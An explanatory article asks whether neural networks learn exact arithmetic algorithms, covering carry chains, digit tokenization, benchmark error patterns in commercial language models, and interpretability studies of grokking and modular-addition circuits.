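# Do neural networks learn exact algorithms? The evidence from arithmetic

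## What it means to do arithmetic exactly

The rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers give one right answer for every pair of numbers, whether the numbers have two digits or two thousand. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values gradually until the program's outputs match a large collection of examples, and nobody writes the rule for addition into the program. Even if a trained network gives the right sum for almost every problem in a test, its parameters may encode either the rule or only something that agrees with the rule most of the time.

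A method is *exact* if it gives the right answer on every valid input of every length. High average accuracy on a test set is a much weaker property, and a lot of the research on neural arithmetic is about the difference between the two.

### Column addition

The school method puts one number under the other, units under units and tens under tens, and works from right to left. Each column adds its two digits and whatever carry came from the column on its right. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and a total of 10 or more sends a carry of 1 to the left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write this as a recursion. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let a_i and b_i be the two digits in column i and c_i the carry coming in, with c_0 = 0. Then:

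- column sum: t_i = a_i + b_i
- digit of the answer: s_i = (t_i + c_i) mod 10, the last digit of the total
- carry to the next column: c_{i+1} = ⌊(t_i + c_i) / 10⌋, the total divided by 10 and rounded down

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 9, and the carried 1 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The hundreds add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the sum is 402.

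The tens column in that example is troublesome because its digits sum to exactly 9, so it sends a carry only if it receives one. A column that sums to 8 or less never sends a carry, and a column that sums to 10 or more always sends one, whether or not it receives one. A run of columns that each sum to 9 is a carry chain, and a carry that enters at the right end travels all the way through. In 99,999 + 1, a single carry starts in the units column and changes every digit to its left.

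When two random digits are added, 45 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 10 or more and always produce a carry, 10 sum to 9 and produce one only if a carry arrives, and 45 sum to 8 or less and never produce one. If c is the chance that a carry arrives at a column far from the right-hand end, then c = 0.45 + 0.1c, which gives c = 0.5. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, credit John Holte with showing that this chance is one half in any number base. By their formula, the chance of a carry approaches one half quickly, reaching 45% after one decimal column and 49.5% after two. Carries are therefore common, but long carry chains are rare, because the chance that k given columns all sum to 9 is 10^-k.

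### How a transformer handles digits

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes in pseudocode. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the basic design, this starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token's identity and another for its place in the sequence. A stack of layers, each with two main parts, then updates the vectors.

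Attention moves information between positions. The network computes a query vector for each position and compares it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the corresponding "value" vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A single pass through the layers produces one token, which joins the text before the next pass.

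Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, divides the work of addition into three parts. Attention pairs up the digits in the same column, MLPs compute the column sums, and token-by-token output passes the carry along. Passing the carry would be straightforward if the answer began with the units, but language models normally write the most significant digit first, and the 4 in 402 depends on a carry that starts in the units column. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), training scores only the token due at each position, even though getting that token right may require carries from columns whose digits come later. The score therefore doesn't directly reward the network for working those columns out completely.

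The tokenizer affects how many digits of the answer a model must produce in one pass. Llama 3 encodes the problem 347 + 231 = as four tokens and the answer, 578, as one, so it must produce all three digits in a single pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 give each digit its own token, so they produce the same answer in three passes. Both schemes are widespread. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM and the early Llama models among those that use single-digit tokens, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models among those that have a token for every number of up to three digits.

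*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. In 12345 + 678, the 8 must be added to the 5, but the 8 is the third digit of its token and the 5 is the second digit of its token. The network has to correct this misalignment before it can add any column.

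### Two goals for learning

A precise statement of what a network should achieve needs a measure of error. Let x be an addition problem and θ the network's parameters, and let the loss ℓ(x, θ) be 0 if the network's answer is right in every digit and 1 otherwise. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set two goals side by side. Statistical learning supposes that problems come from some probability distribution μ, and seeks parameters that minimize the expected loss:

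L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], with x drawn from μ

For sums this is simply the share of wrong answers on problems of the kind that μ produces. Exact learning, a criterion that goes back to work by the computer scientist Dana Angluin in 1988, seeks to minimize the largest loss over all inputs:

L*(θ) = sup over x of ℓ(x, θ)

(György and colleagues state it more generally, to cover tasks with several acceptable answers. Sums have one.)

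Ordinary testing estimates the expected loss well, because the average loss on n random problems normally differs from it by an amount of order 1/√n. The largest loss, L*, is harder to estimate, because when each loss is 0 or 1, a single wrong sum of any length makes it 1. György and colleagues point out that L* also equals the worst expected loss that any distribution of problems could produce. A network is therefore exact when no choice of test problems brings its score below 100%, which is what "knowing how to add" ordinarily means. György and colleagues argue that developers should make exactness the target for deductive reasoning in general.

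### Memorized answers, heuristics and algorithms

Quite different mechanisms inside a network can produce the same good test score. Their results differ on problems that were not in the training set, and differ more on longer ones.

The crudest way to produce correct sums is memorization. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so a large network could store all their sums. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and no network could store more than a tiny fraction of their sums. A network that only memorizes does no better than chance on pairs absent from its training data, including any with numbers longer than those it was trained on.

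A heuristic is a rule that raises the chance of the right answer on some inputs without guaranteeing it. For example, two odd numbers have an even sum, and a number near 300 plus a number near 400 is near 700. Several such rules together may single out one answer. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues proposed a more specific heuristic to explain how three language models add. The network chooses each digit by checking only the next column to the right for a carry. In 147 + 293 the tens sum to 13, so a carry is certain and the rule gets the leading 4 right. In 147 + 255 the tens sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and the rule has to guess. They put its accuracy on the first digit at 97.4%, but that figure treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time and the guess is wrong half the time, so the accuracy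 should be 95%.

A network that relies on heuristics should do about as well on new problems of a familiar length as on its training problems, and its errors should cluster where the heuristics give no clear answer. Its accuracy on longer numbers depends largely on which heuristics it uses. For example, a heuristic about the third digit of a five-digit answer has no obvious use in a fifty-digit one.

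An approximate algorithm produces a full answer for numbers of any length, but it skips or simplifies a step, which makes some digits wrong. Its error rate per digit stays roughly constant as numbers grow, so its exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit is right, falls steadily with length. An exact algorithm's accuracy stays at 100% on new problems, including longer ones.

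The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The one-column lookahead becomes an approximate algorithm if it is applied to every digit in turn. Failure at *length generalization*, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, also does not prove that a network had been relying on heuristics. Phuong and Hutter note that a transformer with learned position vectors has only a fixed number of them. Such a network might carry out the proper steps on every ten-digit sum but have no vectors for the extra positions in a much longer one. It would not be exact in the strict sense, but it would fail for a different reason than a network that guesses the carry whenever the digits in the next column sum to 9.

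### An adder that uses three columns

A made-up example shows how poorly a score can measure exactness. Suppose an adder works out each digit of the answer from that digit's column and the three columns to its right, and treats any carry from further right as zero. Here is its working on 99,999 + 1.

| Column | Column sum | True carry in | True digit | Adder's carry in | Adder's digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
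| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Hundred-thousands | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first four digits are right. For the ten-thousands the adder uses the thousands, hundreds and tens, which all sum to 9. The carry that started in the units lies outside that window, so the adder writes 9 where 0 belongs, and the answer comes out as 90,000 instead of 100,000. The same thing happens with any row of four or more 9s plus 1. (For 9,999 + 1 the answer is 0.)

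The same adder is rarely wrong on random digits. It gets a digit wrong only if the three columns to the right all sum to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. This can happen at 17 places in a sum of two 20-digit numbers, so about 0.85% of sums would be wrong if no sum had more than one wrong digit. The true share is about 0.76%, because a chain of four or more columns that sum to 9 can make several digits wrong in the same sum. The adder's expected loss on random 20-digit sums is therefore under 0.01, but its largest loss is 1.

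The adder's accuracy also depends on the length of the numbers. It gets about 0.3% of random 10-digit sums wrong, 4% of 100-digit sums and 36% of 1,000-digit sums, although it uses the same procedure at every length and its error rate per digit is practically the same. Tests of up to ten digits would therefore give little reason to suspect a flaw. The adder would meet the accuracy threshold in Papailiopoulos's challenge, which is 99% on 10,000 random pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. The challenge's checking script also runs ten edge cases, some with the longest possible carry chains, and those would expose the flaw.

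A perfect test score, like a score of 99%, does not establish that a system adds exactly. With its window widened to twelve columns, the adder has less than a one in twenty million chance of making even one error in 10,000 random 20-digit sums, yet it still fails on thirteen 9s plus 1 and on every longer sum of that form. Getting 10,000 answers right in a row does support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss is below about 0.03% on problems drawn in the same way.

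Chip designers sometimes build adders like this deliberately, for error-tolerant work such as image processing. These adders compute each carry from a limited number of lower bits, because long carry chains are rare on random inputs and waiting for them slows the circuit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics*, calculate how often several such designs go wrong. *Variable latency speculative addition* (2008) presents one that is exponentially faster than traditional adders and wrong on a very small fraction of inputs, along with a reliable version that detects errors and takes extra time to correct them. The decimal adder could be repaired in the same way, by looking further back wherever three neighbouring columns all sum to 9. It would then be exact, but its running time would depend on the numbers being added.

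Trained networks have shown much the same behaviour without anyone designing them to. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studied an earlier kind of network that repeats the same operations more times for longer inputs. The trained model added more than 99% of random test cases correctly, at lengths far beyond its training examples, but failed much more often when a carry had to pass through many digits. The researchers trained a decimal adder 1,121 times from different random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, it was between 7 and 9 digits. The best network reached 112 digits, which is impressive but still not exact. Random tests had revealed almost none of these failures, because random numbers rarely produce long carries.

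### Why arithmetic makes a good test case

György and colleagues distinguish tasks governed by clear rules, where every well-formed input has a well-defined set of correct answers, from tasks like image recognition, where the right answer is defined only through examples that people have labelled. It is hard to say what being correct on every possible image would mean. Addition is a clear example of a rule-governed task. Testers can generate unlimited new problems, so they need not worry that a random 50-digit sum was in the training data. Every intermediate step also has a known correct value, so they can trace a wrong digit to a column, and often to one missing carry.

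Testers can also construct hard cases, but they have to choose them carefully. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) call arithmetic the canonical testbed for learning algorithms. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, they supplement random pairs with numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 + 555. The Neural GPU failed on some problems with repeated digits. For addition, however, these are not the hardest inputs, because every column has the same sum. No carry has to cross a run of columns that sum to 9, so the three-column adder would get all hundred combinations right at any length. Papazov and colleagues support their case with mathematical proofs as well as tests.

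## How often today's models get long sums and products wrong

Commercial language models get many long sums wrong, even when the numbers weren't chosen to be difficult. In early 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a second time with the ability to execute code. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to reply with just the sum. They graded generously, ignoring commas and accepting a reply with several numbers if any of them was the right sum.

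Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for the version with code, which usually computed the sum in a short Python script but still made some errors. Most models already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Bigger models generally beat smaller ones, but all six made many mistakes on long numbers. Bie and colleagues traced 17,971 wrong answers to two kinds of mistake, so at least a quarter of the 70,000 answers were wrong.

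### Shifted numbers and missed carries

One kind of mistake is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted by one or more columns. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that places the second number one column too far to the right would get 5,679,006, the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, for any shift of up to ten columns either way. In this example, an answer beginning 567900 would count. They required only six matching digits because models tend to make more errors as they go. A random wrong answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time, so coincidence can't account for many of the cases.

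The other kind is the close-carry error, a wrong digit just to the left of a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry into it. In 147 + 255, the tens total 10 with the carry from the units, and a model that fails to carry to the hundreds writes 3 there instead of 4. In 10 + 19, the units total 9, and a model that carries anyway gives an answer in the thirties. Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit from the left in each wrong answer. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was 1 too small and the column to its right totalled 10, or if it was 1 too large and that column totalled 9. These two combinations were much more common than any other.

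This category is broader than the failure that the one-column lookahead of Baeumel and colleagues would cause. A model using that heuristic has to guess only where two digits sum to 9. A column can also total 9 because its digits sum to 8 and a carry arrives, or total 10 because its digits sum to 10 and no carry arrives. The heuristic handles both of these cases correctly, and with random digits they make up nearly half of all close carries. Because the count combines them with the cases where the model has to guess, it can't show whether the models rely on the heuristic.

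Misaligned numbers and close-carry errors together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

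The two kinds of error also look different in the answer. A close-carry error typically leaves the other digits intact, so the result is very close to the right one, while a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong.

### The effect of three-digit tokens

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so only these lengths leave no shorter token. A 60-digit number becomes twenty full tokens, while a 61-digit number has an extra token for the one remaining digit and a 62-digit number has an extra token for the remaining two.

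Place value is a plausible cause of the difficulty, though Bie and colleagues didn't test it. Misaligned tokens can't be the cause, because the two numbers in each problem had the same length and so their tokens lined up, unlike those in 12345 + 678. In a 60-digit number, the tokens match the groups that commas would mark, so the last token holds the hundreds, tens and units. In a 61-digit number, the last token holds only the units, and the one before it holds the thousands, hundreds and tens. The network therefore has to treat the same three-digit token differently depending on how many digits the last token holds.

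Other models fit the pattern. Bie and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a series into its repeating cycles, to each model's misalignment rates across lengths. They found a clear three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to use three-digit tokens, but not for the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to give each digit its own token. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misplaced a number, they mostly shifted it by three columns, the width of one full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models mostly shifted it by one.

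Models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help as long as they all have the same length. But the models also differ in size, training data and much else, so this comparison doesn't establish which kind of token is better. Training the same network twice with different tokenizers would be a cleaner test.

### Close carries as independent trials

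Suppose a model gets every ordinary column right and makes an error at each close carry independently with probability p. It then has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting a sum with n close carries right. (Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, has used the same formula in a general argument about long outputs.) About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so if p is 1%, the model gets about 86% of 75-digit sums and 82% of 100-digit sums right. If p is 5%, those figures drop to 46% and 36%.

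Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They left out answers with other kinds of error and chose p for each model so that the formula matched the model's actual error rate. Because this guarantees the right overall score, the test is whether the formula predicts where the errors fall. If each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p, the probability that the first error comes after exactly i correct close carries, counting from the left, is p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, near the units.

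So one successful carry doesn't seem to make the next any more or less likely to succeed. This doesn't mean the models' errors are random. The made-up adder that uses three columns is deterministic, and its errors on random sums would be scattered in almost the same way, because the digit patterns it gets wrong turn up at random. Giving a model the same sum many times would help to show whether its errors are random or deterministic. An exact adder would have p = 0 in either case.

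### Multiplication and arithmetic load

Products require much more work than sums of the same length, because the school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, put 10,000 multiplication problems to models as typed text, as images and, where a model allowed it, as speech. They measured the difficulty of a problem by its "arithmetic load":

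C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. For two n-digit numbers without zeros, C is 4n², or four times the number of single-digit products in the school method. The measure ignores carries, but versions that count them predicted accuracy only slightly better.

Balter and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, in which the log-odds of a correct answer fall linearly as C rises. The table applies their coefficients for typed numerals to numbers without zeros.

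| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | 3 × 3 digits (C = 36) | 4 × 4 digits (C = 64) | 5 × 5 digits (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99.5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These are points on a smooth curve, and the curves typically explain only a bit more than half of the variation in results (less for Qwen3-VL-235B), but the steepness of the drop is still informative. Balter and colleagues also describe a model in which each digit operation fails independently, which gives the same formula as for close carries. If GPT-5.4 made independent errors at a constant rate per digit product, and got half of its answers right at a load of 69, it should still get about 36% right at a load of 100. The fitted curve gives less than 1%, so the risk of error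 per step seems to grow with the size of the problem.

When Balter and colleagues tested only whether models could recognize the numbers, accuracy was above 99% in every format, so most of the errors must arise in the calculation. Models often calculated about as well with numerals in an image as with typed ones. The hardest format was an image of the numbers written out in words, which lowered Grok 4.20's halfway point from 70 to 51.

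Teaching a model one method didn't help. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on around a thousand worked examples of a single method, either column multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting. Over 432 comparisons with the larger model, 117 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. They identified a missing partial product in only eight of the larger model's wrong answers, and a dropped carry in none. Fine-tuning on the general format of a worked solution, with no specific method, also did mostly harm. The training therefore probably disrupted whatever the models were already doing, so the results are little evidence of which method suits them best.

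### Results from October 2026

Newer models with plenty of room to work do far better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems: sums of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The models ran with high reasoning effort, meaning that they could write long working before the final answer, and most had a budget of 32,768 tokens for everything. A reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong. (The comparison served as a benchmark for Mohsenvand's own system, which solved all 220.)

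| Model | Sums of 10–100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) | All (of 220) | Errors from running out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 | 17 of 21 |
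| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 | 48 of 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 | 18 of 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 | 63 of 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 | 68 of 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 | 93 of 99 |

The top three models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model tried each problem once, so the gap between 217 and 216 is not meaningful. The perfect scores on products are impressive compared with the results of Balter and colleagues, because two random 20-digit numbers have an arithmetic load of about 1,450, around twenty times the load at which GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50%.

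Despite these scores, the models are not exact. GPT-6.1 Sol got 3 of the 40 longest sums wrong, which contain 26,000 columns in total. If each wrong answer began with a single slip, the model slipped about once every 8,700 columns. At that rate it would get only about 1% of 100-digit sums wrong, and a test of 20 such sums would most likely show no errors. The problems were also random, so they hardly tested long carry chains. The chance that a random 1,000-digit sum contains six columns in a row that each sum to 9 is about one in a thousand.

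Every wrong answer from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 was complete, well within the token budget, and looked just like a correct one. The wrong answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. A dropped or repeated digit could cause an error as large as 637 digits, because it would shift every digit on one side of it, while a missed carry is very unlikely to change that many digits of a random sum. Mohsenvand doesn't say what caused the errors.

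Most of the other models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Most of these failed more visibly, by running out of tokens. On a 1,000-digit sum, the budget allows about 33 tokens per column, including the final answer, and a model that writes a line or two for each column and then checks its work can use more. Some of these failures might have become correct answers with a larger budget, so the scores partly depend on how concisely a model works. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, since 46 of its 64 errors were incorrect answers in finished replies.

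### Newer models or more written working

The studies by Bie and colleagues and by Mohsenvand differ in at least two ways. Mohsenvand's models were about a year newer and had explicit room for long working, while Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they reply to such a request, but Bie and colleagues don't report how much of this they allowed. Neither study ran the other's models, so other evidence is needed to determine how much each difference affected the results.

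The most direct evidence on the effect of extra working comes from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 at a minimal and a high thinking setting. The benchmark covered 44 combinations of task and number format, including comparisons and conversions as well as arithmetic. On inputs longer than the benchmark's normal range, the high setting raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, removing more than half of the errors, but used 21 times as many tokens. On inputs of normal length, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra working can introduce errors where the model was already reliable.

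The results on the multiplication benchmark are similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, where GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 got almost every problem wrong. It began to make errors only at a load of around 360, in problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Balter and colleagues note that Gemini wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. The models differ in other ways too, so the extra working may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part of it.

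Giving a model room to write out its steps is clearly not enough by itself. Gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 had the same token budget as GPT-6.1 Sol and solved none of the 1,000-digit sums. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of Mohsenvand's problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

Newer models also seem to improve when they write out little working. GPT-5.4's halfway point is 69, against 53 for the older GPT-4o. This is a real gain, but it amounts to only about half a digit more in each number, which is tiny compared with the 20-digit products that GPT-6.1 Sol solved with long working. Most likely, working makes very long problems possible, and better models make fewer mistakes in it and finish within the budget.

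*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, also suggests rapid progress, though a grading error may account for part of it. The test has seven multiplications, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and models get five attempts at each. In May 2025 no model was marked correct on the largest. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. But the answer key for the largest product was wrong in the first round because the grading program, written in JavaScript, had rounded it. OpenAI's reasoning models had solved the other six in 2025, and may have solved the seventh too.

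## How small networks learn modular addition

Commercial models are too large for anyone to trace every step of their arithmetic. Researchers have come much closer to doing so in tiny networks that only do modular addition. For a fixed whole number p, the sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The inputs and the answer all lie between 0 and 112, and counting past 112 returns to 0, much as the hours on a clock start over.

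Modular addition is easier than column addition in one way, because each number is a single token and the network has no digits to line up or carries to pass. But the tokens are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from the sums.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on some of the entries in the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It fitted those examples in under 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it was getting nearly all of the unseen entries right.

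Grokking is a sudden rise to high test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), one of the researchers who named it discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

The delay depends on the amount of data. On one table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the minimum of 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% made generalization take 40–50% longer. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The networks never generalized on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized their examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

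### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes once it has generalized. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), it was nearly 100% accurate on the other 70%. Its method has four steps:

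1. **Turn numbers into angles.** For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. The network's vector for a contains the cosine and sine of this angle, which mark a point on a circle.
2. **Add the angles.** Writing w for 2πk/p, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
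3. **Score every candidate answer.** Each c from 0 to 112 gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The output layer only has to multiply the results of step 2 by fixed numbers and add them.
4. **Sum over frequencies.** The network adds up the scores for a few values of k, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3.19° apart. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°, which add up to 477.9°. Sine and cosine repeat every 360°, so adding the angles wraps around as modular addition requires, and 477.9° is equivalent to 117.9°, the position of 37.

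Representations of numbers as positions on circles are called Fourier features, and language models have them too. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosines of the form in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with this formula, the loss (here, a measure of how far the probability given to the right answer is from 1) fell to about a fifth of its previous value. This suggests that much of the unexplained 5% was noise.

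They also tested the explanation by ablation, switching off part of a network to see what it contributes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they erased the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. This is unusually strong evidence because the formula predicts both which parts the network needs and which it can do without.

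### Why the network needs several frequencies

One frequency is enough in principle, because cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches 1 only at the right answer. But the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score is small. The nearest wrong answers on the circle are one place away and score cos(2π/113), so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, the margin is the same for every frequency k, though which wrong answers score highest depends on k. At k = 14, they are the answers that are 8 too high or too low, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full turn.

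At frequency 35, an answer off by 8 is almost opposite the correct one on the circle and scores −0.99. Adding this second frequency therefore rules out the wrong answer that scored highest at the first, though another wrong answer takes its place. The table adds the network's five frequencies one by one, with equal weight.

| Frequencies | Error of the closest wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
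| 14 | ±8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | ±16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | ±55 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | ±16 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | ±16 | 2.41 |

The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the runner-up, it would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000 if it used one frequency, but only by about 2 if it used all five. Large multipliers need large parameters, which training usually discourages.

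### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention weights fixed at a constant value. The networks with normal attention used the method above, which the researchers call the clock. Those with constant attention could only average the two points, and they learned a different circuit (a subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task), called the pizza.

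The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, in the direction of the angle halfway between them. If a + b stays the same, the average always falls on the same line through the centre, so each answer has its own thin pair of opposite slices. The MLP then doubles the angle to recover a + b. The score becomes:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on the distance between a and b, and it becomes small when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. With p = 59, the first factor can be as small as 0.027, which shrinks an already narrow margin to about 0.00015.

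Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by cutting networks down to a few circles. With one circle, a pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its errors were concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network still got every pair right. Using several circles therefore also corrects errors, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

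In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found another correction inside the pizza networks. Each neuron in the MLP has a main frequency and usually a weaker component at twice that frequency. The weaker component adds most to the correct answer's score when the pizza factor is close to zero. As a result, the plain clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the whole network's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles with the same frequency relationship but judged that they contributed little to the final answers.

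McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these two algorithms are versions of a single one, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because only 10 is on both lists.

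Because 113 is prime, the numbers from 0 to 112 can't be divided into equal groups by their remainders, but arranging them around a circle gives approximate groups. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron that responds to one part of it responds to a run of numbers such as 5, 13, 21 and 29. These are roughly the numbers that leave remainder 5 when divided by 8. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group of this kind, and the number that belongs to all of them gets the highest total score.

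McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. By their formula, when p = 113, six random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin above 0.6. When p is near 10,000, nine would give the same chance of a margin above 0.9. The networks they trained followed this pattern and rarely relied on only one frequency.

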